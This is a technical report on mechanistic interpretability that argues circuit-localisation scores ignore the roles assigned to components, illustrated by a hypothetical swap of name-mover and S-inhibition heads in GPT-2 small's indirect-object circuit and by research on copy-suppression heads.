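# Right components, wrong roles: scoring interpretability methods that find a circuit but mislabel its parts

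## Circuits, components and roles

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training, rather than a programmer, produces the network's procedure, which is somewhere in the millions or billions of numbers called weights. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into three steps: break the network into parts, propose a function for each part, and test the proposals. They add that researchers have too often treated the proposals as conclusions.

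### Inside a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A language model takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would come next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. To study a particular answer, researchers usually track the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 on such sentences in GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer OpenAI model from 2019. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times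 as probable as the wrong one.

At each token position the model holds one long vector, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Every layer adds its own output to this vector, and a final matrix converts it into logits. The stream is a running sum through which the layers pass information to each other. It does no processing of its own, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Researchers can therefore remove or replace one term of the sum and see what happens.

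Attention heads move information from one position to another. Each layer of GPT-2 small has twelve of them, working in parallel, and "head 9.6" means layer 9, head 6. Two separate pairs of weight matrices define a head. The query and key weights (QK) set where it looks: for position i they give each position j, up to and including i, a share Aᵢⱼ of the attention, and the shares add up to one. The value and output weights (OV) set what it writes. Leaving out some details of scaling, the head adds to position i the vector

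hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · OV · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j and OV is the product of the output and value matrices.

The QK and OV sides of a head can do quite different things. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 that is active in rhyming verse. At the end of the word "gleam", it attends to the line break that followed "dream" earlier in the poem. The QK side alone matches the sounds, and the OV side copies the line break, as it would in an ordinary induction head (a head that raises the score of B when A appears again after an earlier sequence A B). A claim about what a head does therefore covers both where it attends and what effect that has, and either part can be wrong. For example, two heads can have the same attention pattern, both attending to "Mary", while one raises the score of "Mary" and the other lowers it.

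The other main kind of component is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which transforms the vector at each position separately and moves no information between positions. MLP layers matter a good deal in some tasks. For example, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, and researchers studying this "Greater-Than" behaviour traced the comparison to the late MLP layers.

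### Finding the parts and saying what they do

A circuit is the part of the network that produces a given behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the current formal definition, in which a circuit is a subgraph. Its nodes are either components, such as attention heads and MLP layers, or features, which are directions in the activations that researchers treat as units of meaning. Its edges are the flow of information between nodes.

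Circuit analysis involves localisation, which finds the nodes and edges that belong to the circuit, and role assignment, which determines what each of them does there. Wang and colleagues alternated between the two at every stage of their IOI study. They traced which heads influence the output or the heads they had already found, then examined the newly found heads' attention patterns and designed experiments to test a guess about their function. Localisation has proved much easier to automate. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, built ACDC, an algorithm that finds the subgraph, and they describe this as the step before functional interpretation. Sharkey and colleagues noted two years later that people still had to describe the roles when using such tools.

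Since the jobs are separate, an analysis can succeed or fail at each. Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, which on Wang and colleagues' account copies the name it attends to, serves as an example:

| | Right role | Wrong role |
|---|---|---|
| **Right component** | "Head 9.9 copies the name" | "Head 9.9 suppresses the name" |
| **Wrong component** | "Head X copies the name", where X has no effect on the task | "Head X suppresses the name", where X has no effect on the task |

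This report is about the top right cell, where the components are right but their roles are mislabelled. This error is harder to notice than those in the bottom row, because removing a wrongly chosen component usually leaves the behaviour unchanged. Removing head 9.9 has an effect whether or not the analyst has labelled its role correctly.

The table is a simplification. A stated role can be partly right, or right only on some prompts, and a component may have more than one right role. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) separates the "what" of an explanation (the algorithm) from the "where" (its place in the network). It reports that several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour perfectly and that one circuit can have several valid interpretations.

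### Ablation and patching

The crudest way to learn whether a component matters is to remove it. Zero ablation sets its output to zero. Mean ablation uses its average output over many prompts instead, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the usual background level. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and the score of "Rome" collapses when a researcher ablates a certain MLP layer. The layer matters, but its role is unclear. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), who give this example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the activations carry many facts at once, including that the sentence is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the statement is about a location. Ablation removes whichever of these the layer was carrying.

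Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the layer's output, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with the saved output in place of the layer's own. If the scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", the layer carries something that differs between the two landmarks. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence would instead find where the model stores the language. Patching can't detect what the two prompts have in common, so the choice of the second prompt determines what the experiment can find.

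The direction of patching also affects which components a researcher finds. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises "Prize" when both words are there. If a researcher patches activations from this prompt into a run on random words, one component at a time, only the neuron restores "Prize", because the head supplies just half of what the neuron needs. Patching from random words into the good run breaks the answer whether the researcher patches the head, the neuron or either word. *PatchLens* (2026), which introduces the technique to non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere. That inference fails in the toy circuit, where patching the head alone does not restore "Prize" even though the head carries information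 the neuron needs. Patching from random words can miss redundant components, since damage to one of two interchangeable heads may show very little. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the IOI heads that copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over.

Both methods change everything downstream of the component. Path patching limits the change to one route, from a component to a chosen receiver. Suppose component A affects the output C. It may do so only through B, or it may act on C directly while B reads A and boosts or cancels part of the signal. Patching all of A's output gives the same result in both cases, but patching just the direct path from A to C has an effect only in the second. Wang and colleagues devised the technique to find the heads that act directly on the logits in the IOI task. They found a handful in the last layers, including some that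 push towards the right name and two that push against it.

These experiments all measure how far the output moved and in which direction. A patch is evidence about a component's role only when the researcher has said what output the patch should produce if the component has that role.

### How researchers score localisation

When a reference circuit exists, the simplest scores are precision (the share of found edges that are in the reference) and recall (the share of reference edges that the method found). If the reference has 20 edges and a method returns 25, 15 of them correct, precision is 15/25 = 0.6 and recall is 15/20 = 0.75. The method ACDC works backwards from the output and cuts every edge whose replacement changes the model's predictions by less than a threshold. On the Greater-Than task it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, so ACDC's precision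 against their circuit was 1.

A different threshold would have given a different circuit, so Conmy and colleagues varied the threshold and plotted recall against the false-positive rate, the share of edges outside the reference circuit that the method includes. The area under this ROC curve is 1 if the method ranks every edge in the reference circuit above every edge outside it, and around 0.5 if it ranks edges at random.

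People found the published circuits, and their findings may have gaps. For the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a model to implement a known IOI circuit, so the correct edges were not in dispute. The best method, a gradient-based estimate of patching effects, reached an area under the curve of 0.81, compared with 0.44 for random scores. Exact patching of one edge at a time reached 0.28, perhaps because it takes so much compute that they could use only a limited number of examples.

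In ordinary models nobody knows the true circuit, and researchers fall back on faithfulness: they ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour is left. MIB's circuit localisation track defines it as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, N the whole network, C the circuit running alone, and ∅ the network with every component ablated. Say the whole network scores 3.5, the fully ablated one 0.5 and the circuit 2.75. Then f = 2.25/3 = 0.75. A circuit that leaves out a head that lowers the logit difference might score 4.1, which gives f = 1.2.

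Whether 1.2 is better than 1 depends on what the circuit is for, so Mueller and colleagues use two measures. They plot f for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges up to all of them. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve. A higher CPR is better, and means the method is better at finding the components that help the task. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, so values of 1.2 and 0.8 count equally against a method and the ideal is zero. To do well on CMD, a method must also find the components that harm the task. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues report the results of a competition built on MIB in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). The best CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small was 2.43, which means that, averaged over sizes, those circuits scored more than twice as far above the fully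 ablated model as the whole model did. Other entries had the best CMD, and the organisers concluded that the best method depends on the measure.

Faithfulness has known weaknesses even as a score for localisation. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) observes that it measures what a circuit can support, not how much the intact model depends on that circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits from four discovery methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, faithfulness gave the better score to the circuit that was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts. They attribute these errors to ablating the rest of the model, which changes the inputs to the circuit. The error rate also depended heavily on the type of ablation. Among circuits they made by editing the published Greater-Than circuit, it was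 4.4% when they replaced the ablated activations with activations from other prompts and 53.4% when they used zeros.

### Why the labels make no difference to these scores

A finished circuit analysis is a pair (C, L), in which C is the set of components and edges and L gives each component a role in words. Precision and recall need only C and the reference circuit. The ROC area needs an importance score for each edge and the list of edges in the reference. Faithfulness needs m(C), which comes from running the network with everything outside C ablated. That run multiplies the same weight matrices whatever the analyst has called them, and CPR and CMD are areas computed from the results. L appears in none of the formulas, so for any other labelling L′

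score(C, L′) = score(C, L)

A circuit's faithfulness score does not depend on how its components are labelled. If a circuit of two heads has a faithfulness of 0.75, with one head labelled "copies the name" and the other "suppresses the name", the score stays the same when the labels are swapped or replaced with "detects commas" and "counts letters".

Better localisation does not fix mislabelled roles. *MechRL* (2026) checks the circuits it finds by measuring the fraction of published components they contain, whether the behaviour collapses without them, and whether a random subgraph of the same size does worse. It takes recovery of the published components to show that the circuit captures the real mechanism. Recovery is good evidence that the search has found the components that earlier researchers identified, but a circuit could pass all three checks even if every label were wrong. A stated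 role affects the score only if the test compares the network's behaviour with what that role predicts, as MIB does in a separate track on causal variables.

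## Name-mover and S-inhibition heads exchanged: a worked example

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is convenient for studying wrong labels because Wang and colleagues gave every head a role and published their evidence. Other researchers now use these roles as a reference. For example, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) tests a theory of ablation on the circuit and treats the heads' roles as settled.

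### The circuit

An IOI sentence mentions the indirect object (IO) once and the subject twice. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Mary is the IO, and the two mentions of John are S1 and S2. The model predicts the next word from the last position, END, which here is the word "to". Three steps are enough to get the answer:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
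2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does this with 26 of its 144 attention heads, which they sort into seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Stated role |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the IO and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
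| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Make the name movers attend less to the subject |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from S2 to S1 and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal by attending to the token after S1 |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about S1 to the token after it, for the induction heads |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over if the name movers are removed |

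The three main classes of heads correspond to the three steps. Duplicate-token heads detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads steer attention away from it, and name movers output the other name.

Wang and colleagues found the classes by working backwards from the output with path patching. They patched in activations from sentences with three unrelated names, which have no single right answer. Of the heads that act directly on the logits, they labelled 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 name movers because these pushed the output most strongly towards the right name. They labelled the two that pushed against it negative name movers.

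They then looked for what makes the name movers attend to "Mary". Earlier heads can affect a head through its values (the information it copies), its keys (what each position provides for matching) or its queries (what is matched against the keys). The name movers' values seemed to just copy the token, and their keys at "Mary" could hold little information about the task because the name comes so early in the sentence. So they patched the paths into the queries at END and found the four S-inhibition heads.

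The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to S2, so the next step was to find which heads affect the values they read there. Two duplicate-token heads, which attend to S1, and two induction heads, which attend to the token after S1, affect these values. Tracing paths into the S-inhibition heads' keys revealed one more duplicate-token head and two more induction heads, all with less tidy attention patterns. Tracing paths into the induction heads' keys revealed the two previous-token heads.

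The backup name movers came last. Of the heads that took over when the name movers were removed, Wang and colleagues kept the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a choice they describe as arbitrary. This class is the least uniform. Before the removal, only four of the eight heads behave much like name movers. Of the others, two attend equally to both names, head 11.2 prefers S1, and head 9.7 attends to S2.

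The circuit is a good but incomplete reference. Running alone, it keeps 87% of the model's logit difference. *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 Small* reports that it kept only about 50%, with wide variation between sentences, in a stricter test that also disrupted connections missing from the circuit diagram. Wang and colleagues also say they lacked time for some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads. The evidence for the name movers and S-inhibition heads is stronger, so these two classes suit a worked example.

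### Scoring the exchange

Suppose an automated method finds exactly these 26 heads and labels 19 of them correctly, but labels the three name movers as S-inhibition heads and the four S-inhibition heads as name movers. Component precision and recall are both 26/26 = 1, while role accuracy is 19/26, or 73%.

Whether the backup heads should count is debatable, because their label describes what they do after an ablation and the task is to explain the intact model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) scores this circuit as 18 heads in six groups, which is the count without the backups. Role accuracy is then 11/18, or 61%. If only the three main classes count, the method has labelled only the three duplicate-token heads correctly, and accuracy falls to 3/10, or 30%. The full total also varies between publications. Wang and colleagues counted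 28 heads in an earlier abstract, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* uses 24.

Some of the agreement would arise by chance, and more of it when one class is large. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing medical AI, gives the formula as

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here pₒ is 19/26 = 0.731. To get pₑ, take each class, multiply its share of the reference labels by its share of the method's labels, and add up the products. The reference has three name movers and four S-inhibition heads, and the method has four and three. In the order of the table above,

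pₑ = (3·4 + 2·2 + 4·3 + 3·3 + 4·4 + 2·2 + 8·8) / 26² = 121/676 = 0.179

and therefore

κ = (0.731 − 0.179) / (1 − 0.179) = 0.67

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 is what assigning the same labels at random would be expected to give. The method's kappa is about two thirds.

Researchers often turn kappa into words with a scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how far observers agree about broken shoulders, uses this scale but concedes that the categories are arbitrary. Applied to the exchanged labels, it gives three different verdicts on one mistake:

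| Heads counted | Labels right | Accuracy | Kappa | Landis and Koch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 | 19 | 73% | 0.67 | Substantial |
| 18, without the backups | 11 | 61% | 0.53 | Moderate |
| 10, in the three main classes | 3 | 30% | −0.04 | Poor |

So kappa doesn't remove the denominator problem. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a review of such measures, warns that kappa depends on the number of categories and how common each one is, and that values from different studies cannot be compared reliably. In this example, the eight backup heads contribute more than half of the chance agreement (64 of 121), yet including them raises kappa from 0.53 to 0.67.

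The right denominator depends on what the score is for. A head picked at random from the 26 has a 73% chance of being labeled correctly. But 30% is a fairer summary of how well the method explains the way GPT-2 small completes the sentence, because the method misassigned two of the three steps.

Accuracy also counts every wrong label equally, so a milder mistake can score lower. Suppose another method had exchanged the name movers with the backup name movers. Eleven labels would be wrong and accuracy would be 15/26, or 58%, compared with 73% for the exchange with the S-inhibition heads. But most heads in both classes copy names, so the explanation of how the model does the task would still be mostly correct.

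A score based only on grouping would miss the original exchange. Haklay and colleagues use one such measure, which pairs the proposed groups with the reference groups so that as many heads as possible match, whatever the groups are called. The exchanged labelling would score 100% because it groups the heads as the reference does. They also report measures that compare the descriptions themselves.

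### Why the two roles are easy to confuse

Both kinds of head help the model to prefer "Mary" to "John", and removing either can destroy that preference. A simplified formula shows why. If a name mover copies whatever it attends to, its contribution to the logit difference is roughly

D = c · (a_IO − a_S)

where c is the strength of the copying and a_IO and a_S are its attention to the two names. Wang and colleagues' measurements support this picture: the more a name mover attends to a name, the more it writes in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81.

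With invented numbers, let c = 5, a_IO = 0.6 and a_S = 0.1, so D = 5 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 2.5. Removing the name mover sets c to 0, so D falls to 0. If we remove the S-inhibition heads instead, and the name mover's attention evens out at 0.35 for each name, D = 5 × (0.35 − 0.35) = 0 again. The logit difference is therefore the same in both experiments, even though the name mover does the copying and the S-inhibition heads control which name it copies.

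The real ablation results could even favour the exchanged labels. When Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone and removed the three name movers, a logit difference of 2.11 remained. Removing the four S-inhibition heads left only 0.24. An analyst who expected the heads that write the answer to matter most would therefore mistake the S-inhibition heads for the name movers. The gap probably arises because the backup heads can stand in for the name movers, but no heads in the circuit can stand in for the S-inhibition heads.

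Loose wording adds to the confusion. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes the name movers as responsible for getting the right answer and the S-inhibition heads for suppressing the wrong one. This is adequate as a one-line summary but too vague for a reference label. Raising "Mary" relative to "John" and lowering "John" relative to "Mary" are the same change in the logit difference, so each description fits both groups. The summary could also suggest that S-inhibition heads lower the score of "John" directly, whereas they reduce another head's attention to John.

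### Telling them apart

The order of the layers rules out the exchange, provided that the label states what the head acts on. Information in a transformer passes only from earlier layers to later ones, so heads in layers 9 and 10 cannot change the attention of heads in layers 7 and 8, as the exchanged labels would require. If the label were merely "suppresses the wrong name", the order of the layers would not rule out the exchange. *Talking Heads* (2024) found the same order in Pythia-160m, where an inhibition head, 6.6, acts on a mover head, 9.5.

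Path patching provides experimental evidence for which heads are the name movers. Patching the name movers' direct paths to the logits should cause the largest drops, and the largest drops come from 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 have their effect through the name movers' queries. The same experiment could be misleading on a damaged model, because after Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, the S-inhibition heads were among those with a positive direct effect on the answer.

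Attention patterns are easier to inspect. From END, the name movers attend to the IO with an average weight of 0.59, and the S-inhibition heads attend to S2 with an average weight of 0.51. This distinguishes the two classes, but it can't establish that a head copies anything, because the negative name movers have the same attention pattern as the name movers.

Wang and colleagues devised the copy score to test whether a head copies names. They take the residual stream at a name, just after the first MLP layer, and multiply it by the head's OV matrix. This gives the head's output if it attended only to that name. They convert the result into logits and check whether the name is among the top five tokens, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. The copy score is the proportion of 1,000 samples in which it is. All three name movers score above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

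A high copy score shows that a head can copy names, but not that it does so in this task. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) ran a similar test on the weights of every head in GPT-2 small. The three name movers passed, and so did 21 other heads, six of them backup name movers. A method that called every head that passed a name mover would therefore be right about 3 of 24.

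The other heads' copying is probably real, but it depends on where they attend. Elhelo and Geva calculated from head 8.11's weights that it ranks the name first for 88% of names. When they ran the model on "This is a document about" followed by a name, the figure was only 23%, but it rose to 92% on a prompt that listed names and their copies. The copy score therefore covers the OV side of the role, and a researcher still needs the attention pattern and the direct effect to show that the head uses this ability in IOI sentences.

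*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tests copying while the model is running. It takes heads in Pythia models that write the repeated subject's name and replaces only the value each head reads at the name's first mention, using the value from a prompt with a different name there. If a head copies, its output should follow the new name, whereas a head that merely boosts whichever name is repeated should be unaffected. The paper reports that the heads have the properties expected of name-copying heads.

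The S-inhibition role is a claim about attention, so these copying tests don't confirm it. To test it, Wang and colleagues patched the paths from all four S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries and measured the name movers' attention. Attention to S1 rose and attention to the IO fell, as expected if the heads have that role. A drop in the logit difference alone would also have been consistent with the heads copying the name.

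*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) turned these tests into rules for many versions of the Pythia models. A name mover must have a direct effect on the logits and a copy score above 10%. This threshold is low, so the rule depends heavily on the direct effect. An S-inhibition head must act on the name movers, and ablating its positional information must lower the logit difference through the name movers, reduce their attention to the IO, and increase their attention to the subject.

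Tigges and colleagues applied the rules throughout training and found that individual heads can change roles while the overall algorithm stays much the same. Head 4.6 in Pythia-160m began to behave as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. A label that was correct for one saved version of a model can therefore be wrong for a later one.

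## Heads that push against the right answer

Later researchers revised the published role of heads 10.7 and 11.10 of GPT-2 small, the negative name movers. This is a real case, unlike the hypothetical exchange of name movers and S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues based the name on the heads' direct effect, which favours "John" over "Mary", and on a variant of the copy score that reverses the sign of the heads' OV matrices. The heads scored 98% on this variant, compared with 12% for an average head.

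Wang and colleagues guessed that training produces heads that lower the score of the right answer because these heads help the model to hedge. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. Suppose the model raises the probability of "Mary" from 0.98 to 0.99. If "Mary" is right, the loss falls by 0.01. If the next word is instead a word whose probability fell from 0.02 to 0.01, the loss rises by 0.69. A head that limits the model's confidence could therefore reduce the average loss, even if it increases the loss on IOI sentences.

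Ablating heads 10.7 and 11.10 one at a time understates their combined effect. The IOI circuit running alone has a logit difference of about 3.1. Removing 11.10 raises it to 3.13, removing 10.7 raises it to 3.27, and removing both raises it to 4.07, apparently because each head makes up for most of the loss of the other. Localisation methods that look only for helpful components will also miss these heads. Mueller and colleagues intended CMD to credit methods for finding harmful components, but *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalise a method for including them.

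### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They concluded that its main role is to stop the model from repeating words too readily, in three steps:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a word that is already in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
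2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

In an IOI sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", which is the right answer. The same three steps then lower its score.

To see how often this happens, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most. In 80% of the sample, the suppressed word was among the model's top ten predictions before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens it lowered most. This is good evidence about cases where the head matters most, but the figure may be lower for ordinary text.

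They also looked for the mechanism in the weights. For the OV side, they calculated how the head would change the score of every token in the vocabulary if it attended to only one token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten tokens whose scores fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, the figure was 78.24% for tokens that received more than 10% of the head's attention.

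For the QK side, McDougall and colleagues supposed that the residual stream contains a prediction of one token and calculated which token the head would attend to most. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, it was the predicted token. But GPT-2 uses the same matrix to encode input tokens and score output tokens, so the head might just be matching a token with earlier copies of itself, as duplicate-token heads do. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation with a token that the model was reading instead of predicting. The match was much weaker, so the head does seem to respond to predictions.

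Both percentages count tokens in the vocabulary under idealised conditions. They show that the head can suppress copying for nearly any token, but not how much of its behaviour on real text is copy suppression.

### Keeping only the claimed mechanism

McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, then measured how much of its effect survived. Unlike the result of an ordinary ablation, this measurement depends on the role assigned to the head.

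The ablation restricts both the head's attention and its output. It keeps what the head reads from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts as the next word, and replaces the rest with averages. It also keeps only the part of the head's output that lowers the score of the token it read from. In the example, the head could still lower "love" after reading "love", but could not raise "war" directly.

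They then compared the result with an ablation of the head's whole direct effect on the logits:

effect explained = 1 − D(claimed mechanism kept) / D(head ablated)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the text. It measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from the original ones. If ablating the head gives D = 0.100 and keeping only copy suppression gives D = 0.025, the effect explained is 1 − 0.025/0.100 = 75%. For head 10.7, copy suppression explained 76.9% of the effect. Restricting only the attention side gave 95.2%, and restricting only the output side gave 81.1%, so most of the unexplained effect comes from restricting the output side.

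Part of the remaining 23.1% is probably a looser form of the same behaviour. When "prisons" appears in the text, for example, the head may suppress "prison" most. In 42% of the cases in which the head attended strongly to a token, that token ranked second to tenth among the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a related form, such as a plural or a capitalised version. The revised label was therefore slightly too narrow, and McDougall and colleagues suggest that "semantic copy suppression" may be a better description.

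Several other results make the 76.9% harder to interpret:

- **The measure matters.** With the loss in place of the divergence, the effect explained is 82% if increases and decreases can cancel each other out, but only 45% if every change counts by its size. The head makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better.
- **Other heads score highly too.** Head 10.7 has the highest score of all the heads in the last three layers, but many of the others exceed 50%. A score of 50% is therefore weak evidence of copy suppression.
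- **The attention side is less well explained than 95.2% suggests.** The ablation chooses which tokens to keep, but it leaves the head's real attention to them in place. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention using only the predicted word's direction in the residual stream, they recovered 25% of the effect. Allowing for related words and fitting two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%.

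Copy suppression is well supported as the head's main role, but "about three quarters" is only a rough estimate of its share of what the head does. We know more about what the head does to a word it attends to than about what determines how strongly it attends.

### Was the first label wrong?

The name "negative name mover" correctly describes what the heads attend to and which direction they push in IOI sentences. But it is too narrow, because the heads also suppress many words that aren't names, and it omits the condition that the model must already be predicting the word. Elhelo and Geva's method, which uses only the weights, produced a similarly narrow label. It classified both heads as suppressing names, which gets the sign right but doesn't reveal that condition.

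The label would be wrong if it meant "works against the right answer". In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model nearly always repeats the false answer and gives the true one 4.13% of the time. Ablating heads 10.7 and 11.10 together reduced this to 0.65%, while multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised it to about 50%. A replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), confirmed that the heads do this by lowering the score of "Google", not by raising that of "Apple".

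These results fit two labels. The heads might suppress statements the model treats as false, or anything it is about to copy. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested these labels by putting the true answer in the first sentence. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, strengthening them should have had little effect on the share of true answers. Instead, multiplying their attention by five brought that share below 90%, and multiplying it by ten brought it below 70%. In 62% of the original GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the true answer. With the heads strengthened tenfold, the model gave the true answer on 71% of those prompts but only 23% of the others. Much of the apparent factual recall was therefore probably copying from the subject's name.

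Copy suppression accounts for all of these results:

| Prompt | Word the heads lower | Effect on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" | Harmful |
| "All's fair in love and" | "love" | Helpful |
| "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" | "Google" | Helpful |
| The same prompt with "Apple" in the first sentence | "Apple" | Harmful |

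The effect on the attended word is negative in every row. The effect on the right answer changes with the prompt, and in the third row it also depends on what the researcher counts as right. After the word "Redefine", one could argue that the right answer is "Google", which would make the heads harmful there too.

The sign of a head's effect can also differ between models performing the same task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found a negative mover, head 19.1, in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the model. This head attends only to the second mention of the subject. It lowers "John" instead of "Mary", and contributes more to the right answer than any other head. *Copying Before Suppression* reports heads in Pythia models that also help by lowering the repeated name, but only once training is well advanced. In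 Pythia-160M, the head that later does this gives the repeated name less than 1% of its attention early in training. Across three model sizes, copying the fully trained head's weights into the early model produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training brings.

The hedging guess is harder to judge, because it is a claim about why the heads exist. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7's direct effect makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, whereas most other heads make it more so. This would be expected if the head existed to hedge, but it could also be a side effect. They don't claim to have settled why such heads form, but they suggest two other possible reasons. The heads might correct crude copying by earlier layers, or they might stop the model from predicting the word it has just read, which is a particular risk when input and output share a matrix.

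### An apparent repair role

Copy suppression also helps explain self-repair, in which other components seem to compensate for an ablated one. After Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, head 10.7 went from lowering the logit difference to raising it. Someone who had labelled the head "lowers the right name" would think it had taken on a new role.

Under the copy suppression account, the head mostly keeps its old role but receives a different input. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the head attends to "Mary" less and suppresses it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in the IOI task to heads 10.7 and 11.10. Backup name movers instead attend to "Mary" more when the name movers are gone, and raise its score.

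*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that self-repair in general comes from a counteracting response that was already active before the ablation. On a task about factual statements in four models, 68 of the 81 downstream directions it examined responded in proportion to the strength of the removed signal. If this argument is right, many components that seem to take on a repair role after an ablation need only one label each, as long as it states what they respond to.

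### Writers and cancellers

The IOI study found two negative heads among 26, but harmful heads can make up a much larger part of a set. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026; not the Wang who led the IOI study) looked for them among heads that carry information about a task the model has to infer from examples. Earlier work found that averaging the outputs of such heads gives a "function vector". Adding the vector for antonyms to an unrelated prompt, for example, can make the model produce antonyms. A researcher who labels all of these heads "carries the task" could easily assume that they all help.

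Wang tested three Pythia models, with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, on two families of labelling rules, giving six settings. Each prompt contained four pairs of numbers from 0 to 7, labelled A or B under a hidden rule, and a fifth pair for the model to label. For example, if the rule is "A when the sum is above 7", then 3,5 is A, 1,2 is B, and the right answer for 6,3 is A. In the family Wang calls hierarchical, the label depends on whether one of the numbers or their sum exceeds a threshold, or on whether the numbers are equal. In the modular family, it depends on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

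Wang assigned the roles and tested them on different prompts:

1. **Screening.** Wang measured each head's direct contribution to the logit difference between the right and wrong labels, and how much of it disappeared when the labels in the examples were shuffled. Adding the heads with the largest contributions overall left 20 to 30 candidates per setting.
2. **Assigning roles.** Pairs of prompts asked about the same numbers but demonstrated different rules. For each head, Wang changed only its direct contribution to the answer and measured what share of the difference between the two prompts this reproduced. Heads that moved the answer at least 5% of the way towards the demonstrated rule were writers, and heads that moved it at least 5% the other way were cancellers, provided that the effect was statistically significant.
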